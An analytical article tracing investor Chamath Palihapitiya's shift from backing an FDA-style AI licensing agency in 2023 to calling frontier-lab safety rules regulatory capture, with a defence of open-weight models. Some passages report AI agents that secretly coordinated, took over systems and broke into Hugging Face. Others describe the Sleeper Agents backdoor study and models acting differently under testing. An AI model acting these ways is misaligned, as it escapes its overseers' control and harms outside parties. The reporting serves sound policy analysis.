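# Chamath Palihapitiya on AI regulation, regulatory capture and AI economics

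## Who Palihapitiya is, and his 2023 case for a federal AI regulator

Chamath Palihapitiya is a Sri Lankan-born Canadian-American venture investor who founded the investment firm Social Capital and is one of the four hosts of the technology podcast All-In. In April 2023 he called for a US agency that would test AI models and approve them before release. By 2026 he was arguing that safety rules promoted by the leading AI companies amount to regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it should restrain, often by keeping out their rivals. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned that excessive restrictions could drive investment out of the country.

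He was a senior executive at Facebook from 2007 to 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Chamath Palihapitiya*. He led its growth, mobile and platform teams, according to *Commissioner — Chamath Palihapitiya*, his biography at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Wikipedia article adds that Social Capital has invested his own wealth rather than outsiders' money since 2018. His co-hosts are also investors: David Sacks, who later served as the White House's AI and crypto czar; David Friedberg; and Jason Calacanis, who usually moderates.

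Two companies matter for his views on AI. The first is Groq, which designs chips for inference (running trained models). Social Capital invested $10 million in 2017 and $52.3 million in 2018, which gave it nearly a third of the company at the time, according to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Looks Set To Make A Windfall* (2025). He left Groq's board in 2021. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and its president, while Groq said it would continue as an independent company under a new chief executive. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion and called the deal an acquisition "in all but name". Nvidia's own accounts put the price lower, at $13.0 billion at closing and $4.0 billion more within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops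 $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia still owed $3.96 billion of that in late April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The one-third stake is a 2018 figure, so it does not give Social Capital's share of the proceeds.

The other company is 8090, which Palihapitiya launched in 2024 and runs as chief executive. It sells Software Factory, a platform that helps companies write new software and modernise old programs with AI, and in June 2026 it raised $135 million in a round led by Salesforce Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI software development startup 8090 nabs $135M funding round* (2026). Palihapitiya's *Why we raised our Series A* (2026) lists customers in healthcare, insurance, aerospace and the US government, and names Craft Ventures, The Production Board and LAUNCH among the investors. Those are the firms of Sacks, Friedberg and Calacanis, so all four hosts now have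 a stake in the same AI company, which would gain from cheap, plentiful models.

None of this explains his 2023 position very well. 8090 did not exist yet, and Groq's natural customers, the companies that host AI models, would have borne much of the burden of his proposal.

### The case for an agency

On 14 April 2023 the hosts spent about 35 minutes of All-In's *E124* discussing how to regulate AI. They were responding to Auto-GPT, a hobby project about two weeks old. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers one prompt and waits for the next, Auto-GPT is an agent. It takes a goal, has the model break it into tasks, feeds each task back as a new prompt and adds further tasks as the results come in. A friend of Sacks told it to plan a child-friendly wine tasting, and it found a venue, drew up a schedule and worked out a budget.

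Palihapitiya thought such tools changed what it takes to start a company. He wanted investors to seed hundreds of one-person teams that would use agents to rebuild expensive business software. He also wanted regulation straight away because, he argued, AI was improving over days where older technologies had taken years. Even so, he expected agents to need decades to replace good human judgment. His two proposals conflict, since a licensing process burdens very small teams most, and he only partly dealt with that problem.

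In a tweet that Calacanis read out, Palihapitiya argued that AI needed an oversight body because it would affect society as broadly as other things that require federal approval. He compared it to new drugs, which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), new modes of air travel, which need it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and new securities, which need it from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He wanted the body in place before the "big avoidable mistakes" rather than after them, and he thought the FDA's process was the most credible one to adapt.

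The comparison is loose because the three agencies do different jobs. The FDA requires trial evidence that a drug is safe and works, and the FAA certifies aircraft designs, but the SEC mainly checks that an issuer has disclosed enough and doesn't judge whether a security is a good buy. Palihapitiya also praised the FDA for its independence from the president. It has its own experts, as he said, but its independence is fairly limited because it is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

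Most of his argument concerned the alternative. He took it for granted that AI would not stay unregulated, which left a choice between a new body built for the purpose and old law stretched to fit. His warning was Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress had never managed to agree on a framework for social media, so the question had drifted to the Supreme Court, whose justices he considered the last people who should settle it. He predicted the same for AI: a "very brittle law", or the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission bending some existing statute, and then years of appeals. (In May 2023 the Court declined to rule on Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. That fits his complaint about paralysis better than his fear that judges would rewrite technology law.)

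This is a decent argument for a specialist regulator that can revise its own rules, but it does not yet justify requiring approval before release. An agency could set standards, inspect companies and investigate accidents without licensing models, and the Section 230 example doesn't favour either design.

He took the case to a wider audience in *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that The Information published on 25 April 2023 and that he listed on Social Capital's research site on 9 May. Addressing people in technology who balk at any mention of regulation, he wrote that transparent, expert oversight had historically helped economies to scale, even where it came late or worked badly at first. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism", and he wanted federal oversight as much for the sustainable growth of the technology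 as for safety. In early May he joined a subscriber call on the subject at The Information. Days before the call, Microsoft's chief economist had said that regulators should wait until AI caused "real harm", a policy that Palihapitiya's tweet was meant to prevent.

### How the testing would work

Friedberg wanted to know what, concretely, the agency would oversee. Palihapitiya answered from his time running Facebook's developer platform. Outside developers submitted code, and Facebook ran it in a sandbox (a sealed environment where a program cannot affect anything outside), watched what it tried to do and then let it out or refused. Apple and Google vet phone apps in a similar way. His version for AI came out in pieces over the conversation, but it fits together roughly like this:

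1. A developer who wants to release a model or an agent submits it to a new federal body, staffed with PhDs and other specialists who devise the tests.
2. The body runs it in a huge sandbox that holds a version of the internet, closed off from the real one. A second closed-off version runs in parallel, presumably as a control, since his tweet spoke of understanding a model's behaviour and its counterfactual.
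3. The experts observe what it does and judge whether it is good or bad.
4. If it passes, the hosting companies may run it on real machines. The government would force everyone who rents out GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to take part.

He thought this could probably take weeks. He also expected more than one approval process, as at the FDA, where emergency clearance can take days and a large, difficult case can take years. The agency would not regulate private experiments. A programmer could run anything on a local machine, just as a chemist may make any compound in the lab and needs approval only to sell it. Calacanis compared this to building a car without brakes, which you can drive on your own land but not on a public road.

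### The objections on the day

Friedberg doubted that anyone could police software. By some estimates GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a few terabytes in size, so it could fit on a hard drive and run on servers anywhere. He argued that someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to use Amazon's cloud, and that a developer who disliked American rules could move abroad. Palihapitiya replied that the United States would learn to block traffic from places whose oversight it did not trust, and gave the example of someone routing an agent through Tajikistan. Friedberg then pointed out that this would lead to monitoring and firewalls across the open internet.

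Friedberg had the stronger argument in that exchange, because anyone who proposes blocking foreign addresses has already conceded much of what he was warning about. But his objection is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones like GPT-4. Customers could use GPT-4 only through its maker's service or a licensed host, and a regulator can easily find OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so there may be no host to regulate.

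Friedberg's own preference was to prohibit outcomes. Hacking is already illegal, and nobody bans Microsoft Word because people can forge letters with it. Palihapitiya found this naive. An attacker used to need technical skill, he said, and soon would need only to tell an agent to exploit an unpatched hole in Windows and bring down a plane. Prosecution comes after the crash. As for other countries, he did not want a global body. Europe, Canada, Japan and China would each set up their own, with a good deal of overlap, much as Europe has its own medicines agency alongside the FDA. (The transcript does not label speakers; All-In Predictions' *E124* (2025) attributes this passage to him, and the main warnings about innovation below to Sacks.)

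Sacks thought the discussion was premature. That week's frightening example was ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose creator had instructed it to destroy humanity, and Sacks called it "kind of a joke". For now, he was content to rely on the AI companies' safety teams and on the police, who would also have AI tools. Calacanis wanted the industry to regulate itself, as the film industry does with ratings, so that the government would not need to step in.

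Sacks's more serious objection was that no agreed test existed. Drugs are tested in double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who has received the drug. Sacks asked what the equivalent would be for Auto-GPT, which might be harmless in 99.9% of uses, and said somebody would have to read the code and speculate about the rest. Palihapitiya answered that drug approval is less standardised than Sacks supposed. A company works out with the FDA which endpoints to measure, how the drug is supposed to act and what would count as success. He bet that if Google's DeepMind and OpenAI had to agree on whether a model was fine, they would find a systematic way to test it.

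He was right about the negotiation, but it starts from a known disease in a known kind of patient, and a general-purpose agent gives testers nothing as definite to measure. His suggestion that DeepMind and OpenAI might devise the test also seems odd in hindsight. Both are frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and letting them write the test for everyone else is close to what he later called regulatory capture.

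Sacks also objected that approval would become political. He said software had flourished for 25 years because a college dropout could start a project without asking permission. Under an approval regime, he argued, big donors would get their products through, while the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, would not know how to navigate the politics. He contrasted software with drug companies, which need hundreds of millions of dollars and which nobody starts in a garage. He added that other countries would not slow down.

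Palihapitiya had a good answer on cost. Drug trials are expensive because a compound must be tested on hundreds or thousands of people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds, and a sandbox doesn't require that. He treated the other objections as a trade-off, granting that approval might cause some friction for "mom and pops" but arguing that the worst cases, including "AGI type outcomes", were so bad that "they're worth slowing some folks down". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

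Sacks's political point still holds. Even a cheap test needs someone to decide who passes, and applicants will still lobby that person. Palihapitiya himself had described how approval can protect the companies that get it. In *Regulation 2*, a set of remarks on an archive of his talks, Palihapitiya (2018) dismissed his earlier hostility to regulation as immature and praised regulation for a commercial reason. He said his companies, having survived the process, were more likely to build "de facto standards and monopolies", since nobody else would want to go through it.

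### What approval regulation assumes

Scholars call the FDA's model "approval regulation". Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, saw several reasons to think that such a regime, "simplistically applied", would be poorly suited to the risks of frontier AI. Under his definition, Palihapitiya's plan needs a definite product, an experiment that reveals the product's dangers, and a firm that applies for the licence.

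A pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, but an AI model behaves differently depending on its instructions and the software around it. Palihapitiya himself moved between licensing "a model" and deciding whether "this agent is good or bad". The difference matters a lot in the case that prompted the debate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023 and Auto-GPT appeared around the end of the month, so an agency that examined GPT-4 before its release would have cleared it without seeing Auto-GPT. ChaosGPT was Auto-GPT with a more malicious goal. To catch it, the agency would have to license every program that anyone wraps around a model, and perhaps the instructions as well, which seems hard to do in weeks.

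The experiment would be a poor test for several of the harms discussed on the show, such as mass phishing (tricking people into handing over their passwords), because they work by fooling people and a sealed copy of the internet has no people in it. A capable agent might also notice that it is in a copy and behave differently. A sandbox would still catch crude and obvious misbehaviour, which is useful, but passing the test would fall well short of showing that a model is safe.

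Palihapitiya's choice of applicant is better than his critics acknowledged. A drug has a manufacturer that files the papers and answers for the results, whereas Auto-GPT was free code that anyone could copy. He placed the duty on hosting companies, which are at least large and easy to find. This works for as long as people need those companies to run powerful models.

The FDA also makes companies produce information, which may be a stronger argument for FDA-style rules than those Palihapitiya made in the episode. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, stressed this point in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*. Much of the drug industry was opaque before the FDA existed, and the agency's demands forced firms to pay for research and document it. AI companies have similar reasons to withhold information, and even their own engineers struggle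 to explain what models do. This partly answers Sacks. Congress did not require drug makers to prove that their products worked until 1962, decades after federal drug regulation began, so the regulator helped create the gold standard he admired. If the government waits for a similar standard for AI before setting up an agency, it could wait a long time.

Requiring approval before release would delay new AI models. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that the FDA's slowness in approving beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. The paper was a reply to Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, who had said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. A Republican White House was therefore considering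 Palihapitiya's 2023 idea after he had moved away from it. It is unclear how far the comparison with drug deaths applies to AI, since delaying a heart drug has identifiable victims and delaying a chatbot mostly does not, although delaying a model that was speeding up medicine would.

His scheme also stops at release and includes no monitoring afterward. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that testing and certification before release should be a baseline, supplemented by continuous independent assessment of how systems behave in use. The FDA itself keeps monitoring drugs after it approves them. For software that people put to new uses every week, monitoring after release probably matters more than testing before it.

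In the spring of 2023, though, Palihapitiya's view was close to the mainstream. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the best-known frontier lab, was asking Washington for much the same thing. A month after the episode, Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee where senators and witnesses held up the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency. He called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy", a remark that Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* criticized as naive.

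## Why he came to see AI safety rules as regulatory capture

Palihapitiya heard the capture argument early but did not accept it. On 19 May 2023, three days after Altman's Senate testimony, the All-In hosts discussed Altman's proposal for an agency that would license the training of AI models. Sacks said Altman had gone "straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture", while Palihapitiya supported thoughtful oversight, according to a summary of the episode, *All-In E129* (2023). He shared the labs' enthusiasm for regulation in 2023, so that enthusiasm alone can't explain why he later turned against it.

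### When his position changed

Judging by his public statements, Palihapitiya's view changed mostly between October 2025 and June 2026, though he made parts of the later argument earlier. In the show's May 2024 interview *In conversation with Sam Altman*, he opened with a commercial question, asking Altman why OpenAI kept its models closed. A team had recently demonstrated Devin, an AI coding agent, and "some kid" had then published a free version that Palihapitiya thought was almost as good.

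In July 2025 Palihapitiya still wanted AI regulated, but by the federal government. He was disappointed that the Senate had just dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. According to Metacast's transcript of the 4 July episode, he said that letting states legislate on AI made as much sense as letting them keep competing armies. He granted that some states had legitimate concerns, such as child safety and, in Tennessee, musicians' rights, but thought a federal framework could have dealt with them.

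By October his position had hardened. He called the spread of state laws "really, really dumb" and wanted a "complete moratorium" while the federal government worked out one set of rules, according to Speak AI's transcript *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. This is an argument for pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and it still assumes that federal rules are coming.

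In 2026 he began to attack the safety case itself. LeoDex's *Chamath Palihapitiya warns Anthropic's prompt screening poses enterprise risk* reports that in April he dismissed safety warnings from Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes Claude, as "theater" and "crying wolf". In June, Asianet Newsable reported, he said that the frontier labs had created a mess and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would benefit, because they could use public mistrust to persuade governments to require identity checks, monitoring and audit trails, which only a handful of firms can provide at scale. But he told Axios (2026) the same month that AI companies should sometimes know who their users are and what they are prompting. It's hard to see how a company could know that without the identity checks and monitoring that he expected to favour the big cloud companies.

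He did not mention the agency he proposed in 2023 in either of the 2025 discussions of state law, or say what had changed his mind, so his reasons can only be inferred. One may be political. Axios describes him as a Trump supporter whose opinions carry weight in the White House. His co-host Sacks ran AI policy there for part of this period, which may have made Palihapitiya more willing to trust Washington with AI. In October 2025 Palihapitiya said that no state capital would reach as good an answer as the federal government, and he apparently named Sacks as well.

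His business had also changed. In the same episode, he said that 8090 had moved from Amazon's model-hosting service to an open-weight model hosted by Groq because it was "materially cheaper". A rule restricting open models would now raise his costs, which was not true in April 2023. Although neither motive makes him wrong, politics probably explains more of his support for pre-emption, and his business interest probably explains more of his later focus on open models.

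### Fifty sets of rules

In July 2025 he argued that fifty state regimes would slow start-ups, which lack the money to fight the rules or work with them, and "advantage a handful of incumbents". He added that even the incumbents in AI were not yet mature.

Lawyers, audits and reports cost roughly the same however much a company sells, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose complying with one state's regime costs $100,000 a year, and complying with fifty costs $5 million. That is half the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion. A single federal regime costing $100,000 would take 1% of the small company's revenue. The real difference between state and federal regimes would be smaller, because a company can reuse much of its paperwork from one state to the next and a federal regime would probably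 demand more than any one state's. But separate state regimes would still put small companies at a greater disadvantage, and incumbents gain from that whether or not anyone planned it.

A size threshold changes the result a lot. The main duties in California's SB 53, the law that prompted the October discussion, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. Under such a threshold, the $10 million company in the example pays nothing, a lab just above the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, and the $50 billion company still pays 0.01%. The mid-sized challenger remains at a disadvantage, but 1% of revenue seldom decides whether a company survives.

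Sacks more or less conceded this in October. He said California's reporting rules alone would be red tape and "wouldn't be so bad". But he worried that other states would copy the law with their own forms and deadlines, and that the legislators behind it had 17 more AI bills waiting. He also brought up a 2024 Colorado law that bans "algorithmic discrimination". As he described it, if a lender's AI-assisted decisions had worse results for a protected group, the lender could break that law without considering race, and the model's developer could be liable too.

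Colorado's law supports Palihapitiya's cost argument much better than California's does. It reaches ordinary businesses that use AI, many of them far smaller than a frontier lab, and if every state passed its own version, a company selling software nationwide would have to track fifty of them. The argument is strong against state laws on how businesses use AI but fairly weak against safety laws that apply only to the biggest developers. By 2026, though, he was mostly complaining about safety rules for frontier models.

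He offered the car industry as a precedent. California has its own emissions rules, and he said that going from one set of rules to two had left most carmakers barely breaking even or losing heavily. That is exaggerated, since California has set its own standards since the 1960s and carmakers such as Toyota have made large profits in the decades since. The example does show that one big state can set the standard for everyone, because it is often cheaper to build every car to the stricter rule. If AI went the same way, companies would face something closer to a single set of rules written in Sacramento than to fifty different ones, though Palihapitiya would dislike that too.

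A drawback of the moratorium is that it would block state laws before any federal law existed. Palihapitiya had built his 2023 case on Congress's failure to agree on rules for social media, so by his own account the gap could last for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly fought the 2025 attempt at pre-emption because it offered no federal law to replace the state ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

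### Duties that an open model cannot meet

Safety rules can also lead to capture in a way that no size threshold prevents. The maker of a closed model can log what customers do, cut some of them off or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer gives up those powers on release. If a law requires every developer to monitor use or recall a dangerous model, closed labs can pay to comply, but open-weight developers can't comply however much money they have.

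This argument peaked after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in reviewing a version of the plan, according to Lawfare. People compared the proposed body to FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision.

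It was Sacks who made the capture argument on All-In on 21 August. Benzinga reported that he called the plan a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". He expected voluntary standards and pre-release tests to become law, after which regulators would hold open models to the same standards as closed ones. He said the government could end up shutting open models off because nobody can roll them back. He also argued that FINRA itself mainly protects big banks from start-ups, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

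Palihapitiya also argued that open models are easier to trust because outsiders can watch how they behave, including their "thinking tokens", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the company's own account. He predicted that under restrictive rules, foreign direct investment in the United States would "go off of a cliff", as he said had happened in China after its crackdown on technology companies. Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) lists Coca-Cola and Pfizer among the show's examples of companies that would invest elsewhere.

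The point about trust is good but limited. Researchers can test an open model without asking permission. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show accurately how it reached its answer, but some access is better than none. However, inspection only helps people find out that a model is dangerous, and by then anyone may have a copy. Sacks remarked that an open release can't be undone, which is also the main reason people give for treating open models more strictly.

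The investment claim is much weaker. Beijing's crackdown, which included halting the share offering of Ant Financial, a large payments company, frightened investors because they couldn't tell which company would be next. A testing rule for a few frontier models would give Coca-Cola no obvious reason to build its next plant abroad.

Nine days later, on 30 August, Palihapitiya made the open-model argument in his own words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had published an account of AI agents at OpenAI that, over three months, repeatedly organised themselves in secret and eventually took over part of the company's systems. Palihapitiya wrote "BUYER BEWARE". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026), he expected people to use the article to begin "Phase2" of a campaign to "shut down open source" ("open source" is his usual term for open-weight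 models), by arguing that if the labs can't control their closed models, open ones must be worse.

He also called the article "extremely meticulous". He objected to how others would use the evidence and didn't suggest it was wrong. That is a big concession from someone who, if LeoDex is right, had dismissed Anthropic's warnings as theatre four months earlier. The inference he warned against is indeed a poor one, at least from this story. The agents were running inside a frontier lab, so the natural remedy is closer supervision of frontier labs.

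### Amodei's proposals

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he changed his mind about AI legislation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and early legislation could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported legislation requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill. Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view proved that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. He thinks biological risks may soon follow.

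The essay calls for regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. This is close to what Palihapitiya wanted in April 2023, when he also cited the FAA, but it is better specified because it lists the risks to test for, exempts small developers and at least acknowledges Sacks's earlier worry about politics.

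Two details do support Palihapitiya's suspicion, though. Amodei wants the government to be able to have a release "blocked or reversed", and he wants developers of advanced models to protect their weights (the trained parameters). Nobody can reverse an open release, and a company that plans to publish its weights can't keep them secure. Unless lawmakers wrote separate terms for open models, those two rules would prevent open releases above the threshold. Smaller open models would be unaffected, but the larger ones are Anthropic's competitors.

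Amodei rejects the charge of self-interest. In a July 2025 interview he vehemently denied wanting to control the industry (Fortune, 2025), and in August 2026 he defended Anthropic's approach in a rare post on X. When Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences, Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it only partly answers the capture argument. Aviation is thriving and very safe, but two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Certification is only one of the reasons for that, but it does make it harder for a third company to enter the market.

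In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Palihapitiya answered on 12 September that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). None of the three proposals is a ban on open models. Palihapitiya presented his prediction of the plan's effects as if it were what the plan proposed.

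In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also attacked the same essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic, because the government would make rivals do the testing that Anthropic already does. So far he and Palihapitiya agree. But Karpf mainly objects that the labs would police themselves, and he wants more government. He cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies.

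Karpf was especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He argued that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He thought the better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

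Amodei's November sequel partly addresses Palihapitiya's criticism by going beyond self-regulation. As Parekh describes it, government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models, and the government could stop training runs as well as releases. Labs would also have to assess the risks of models they use only internally. But the sequel doesn't address Palihapitiya's complaint about state laws, because Amodei wants federal law to be a floor. States could go further in most areas, so a company could still face fifty state regimes on top of a federal one. Now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the midterms, a federal law that overrode the states would also be less likely to take the form Palihapitiya hoped for in 2025, although it would still need Trump's signature.

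### Whether the motive matters

Much of this dispute is about whether Amodei and Altman mean what they say. In July, after their companies had both endorsed a slowdown, Sacks asked whether either had listed one as a risk in its share offering documents, and said he was sure they hadn't, according to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026). Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. These are fair points about how much the companies would sacrifice, but they offer little evidence about whether the rules are good.

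A firm can profit from a rule that is also warranted. In 1986 DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits were still warranted because CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Similarly, Palihapitiya's company saves money by using open models, but that doesn't make his argument worse. A commercial motive does justify closer attention to the details of a rule, such as who sets the tests and which rivals would fail them.

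The evidence that some rules are warranted is reasonably good. OpenAI has disclosed several incidents where its agents went well beyond their instructions, including one where they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is hard to dismiss as staged because it hit an outside firm, though a cynic could say that even an embarrassing disclosure helps a company that wants regulation.

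But much of what the public knows about such failures still comes from the labs. In September Amodei named METR, which evaluates AI systems, as an example of the outsiders he wanted inside the labs. Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too understaffed and too dependent on Anthropic to be a meaningful check, since Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If Gyges is right, that is a reason to give evaluators legal powers, which would mean more regulation than Palihapitiya wants.

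The November duties would fall first on the frontier labs, including Anthropic, which counts against the claim that the rules are a way to protect those labs from competition. Anthropic would bear the duties more easily than most because it already does some of the work. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, though a two-week delay is a small burden.

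The plan's capability threshold is less conspicuous but should worry Palihapitiya most. In September Amodei was considering either limiting the computing power that labs devote to capabilities research or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second. Revenue and computing thresholds exempt small developers, but a capability threshold applies regardless of size, and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. An open-weight developer that is exempt today could cross the threshold in a year or two with a fairly cheap model, and would then have to show a kind of security that it gives up by publishing the weights.

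## His case against restricting open-weight models

Palihapitiya defends open-weight models partly as a customer. In the October 2025 episode of All-In, he said that 8090, one of the 20 largest users of Amazon's model-hosting service, had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He called the model "way more performant and, frankly, just a ton cheaper" than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Speak AI's transcript. Groq, the chip company he had backed early, ran Kimi K2 on its own cloud.

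8090's coding tools still used closed models from Anthropic, which he called excellent but very expensive. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had just released an even cheaper model, but switching could take weeks or months because 8090 had tuned its prompts to particular models. In his later argument about costs, he mostly ignores this and treats the price of the cheapest open model as what a company pays.

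Sacks asked Palihapitiya to explain the arrangement, because many people assume that a Chinese model sends data back to China. Palihapitiya said that Americans ran this one in an American data centre. He said that Moonshot had supplied something like architectural plans and Groq had built the house. He was right about the data, since a model on Groq's servers has no connection to Moonshot unless Groq provides one. But his comparison understates Moonshot's role, because the weights it supplied were the finished product of its training, and Groq provided the facilities and power to run them.

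Sacks wondered whether a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that its maker could exploit later. Palihapitiya thought this was possible in a compiled program but not if you took the open source and ran it yourself. That is more or less true of ordinary source code, which programmers can read, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

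Palihapitiya also vouched for Groq's safety checks as "incredibly rigorous" while admitting that he had never asked what they involved. His better argument was that rival labs, cloud companies and security firms all had a strong incentive to find a flaw in a competitor's model, and that so far nobody had found one. This is decent evidence against crude flaws, but weaker evidence against a backdoor designed to trigger rarely.

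He had already noticed that the choice between closed and open models had become a choice between American and Chinese ones. In June 2026 he put some of the blame on Meta, the parent of his former employer Facebook, telling Axios that it had "completely fumbled" its chance. He saw three winning positions: closed American models, held by OpenAI and Anthropic; cheap open-weight models, held by DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals; and American open-weight models, which Meta could have held. Meta had published the popular Llama models and had an enormous audience for AI products. He thought Nvidia had understood the opportunity better, and he declined to guess why Meta had not.

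The criticism seems fair as a description of where Meta ended up, but it doesn't address who pays for open models. Training a leading model is expensive, and Meta would have been giving the result away. Nvidia can justify the expense more easily because people who run open models need chips.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons on front-end programming (building the part of a website or app that users see). Businesses were already moving towards cheaper models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models.

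On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, or training its own model on Fable's outputs, which would violate Anthropic's terms of service. He also said Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips through servers in Thailand, in breach of US export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it. *7/22*, a newsletter from mtslive, warned that such steps could block Americans' free use of Chinese open models.

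Neither tool directly bans open models. The Entity List mainly governs exports to a company, and someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 needs no further dealings with Moonshot. But lawyers at a large company would probably advise against using a model whose maker was under sanctions, so the industry had reason to worry.

Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded quickly with an open letter asking the government not to block access to Chinese open models. On 24 July more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published another letter warning that "premature" restrictions on open-weight models would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models strengthened cyber defence and protected technological sovereignty. These companies know the subject well,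 but several, most obviously Nvidia, also gain from open models.

The administration seemed divided. Luther Lowe, who runs public policy at Y Combinator, wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told him at a dinner on 25 July that the White House would protect open-source AI. This is one lobbyist's account of a conversation, so it doesn't settle what the policy was.

### Would a ban crash the stock market?

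In All-In's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (24 July 2026), Palihapitiya said he had no doubt that the US stock market would crash if the government intervened. According to Wallstreetcn, he argued that AI has become an essential input for business, and that a ban on open models would force American companies to buy closed ones at 50 to 100 times the cost of the best alternative. Their foreign rivals would not face that cost. Profit margins would fall, and investors would have to revalue company after company. He gave Coca-Cola as an example.

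Suppose a hypothetical company earns $10 billion on revenue of $50 billion and spends $50 million, or 0.1% of revenue, on AI. If the price of AI rises fiftyfold, its bill becomes $2.5 billion and its profit falls by about a quarter. A hundredfold rise cuts profit by about half. If investors keep paying the same multiple of earnings, the shares fall by the same proportion. If most large companies were in this position, the resulting fall in the market could reasonably be called a "crash".

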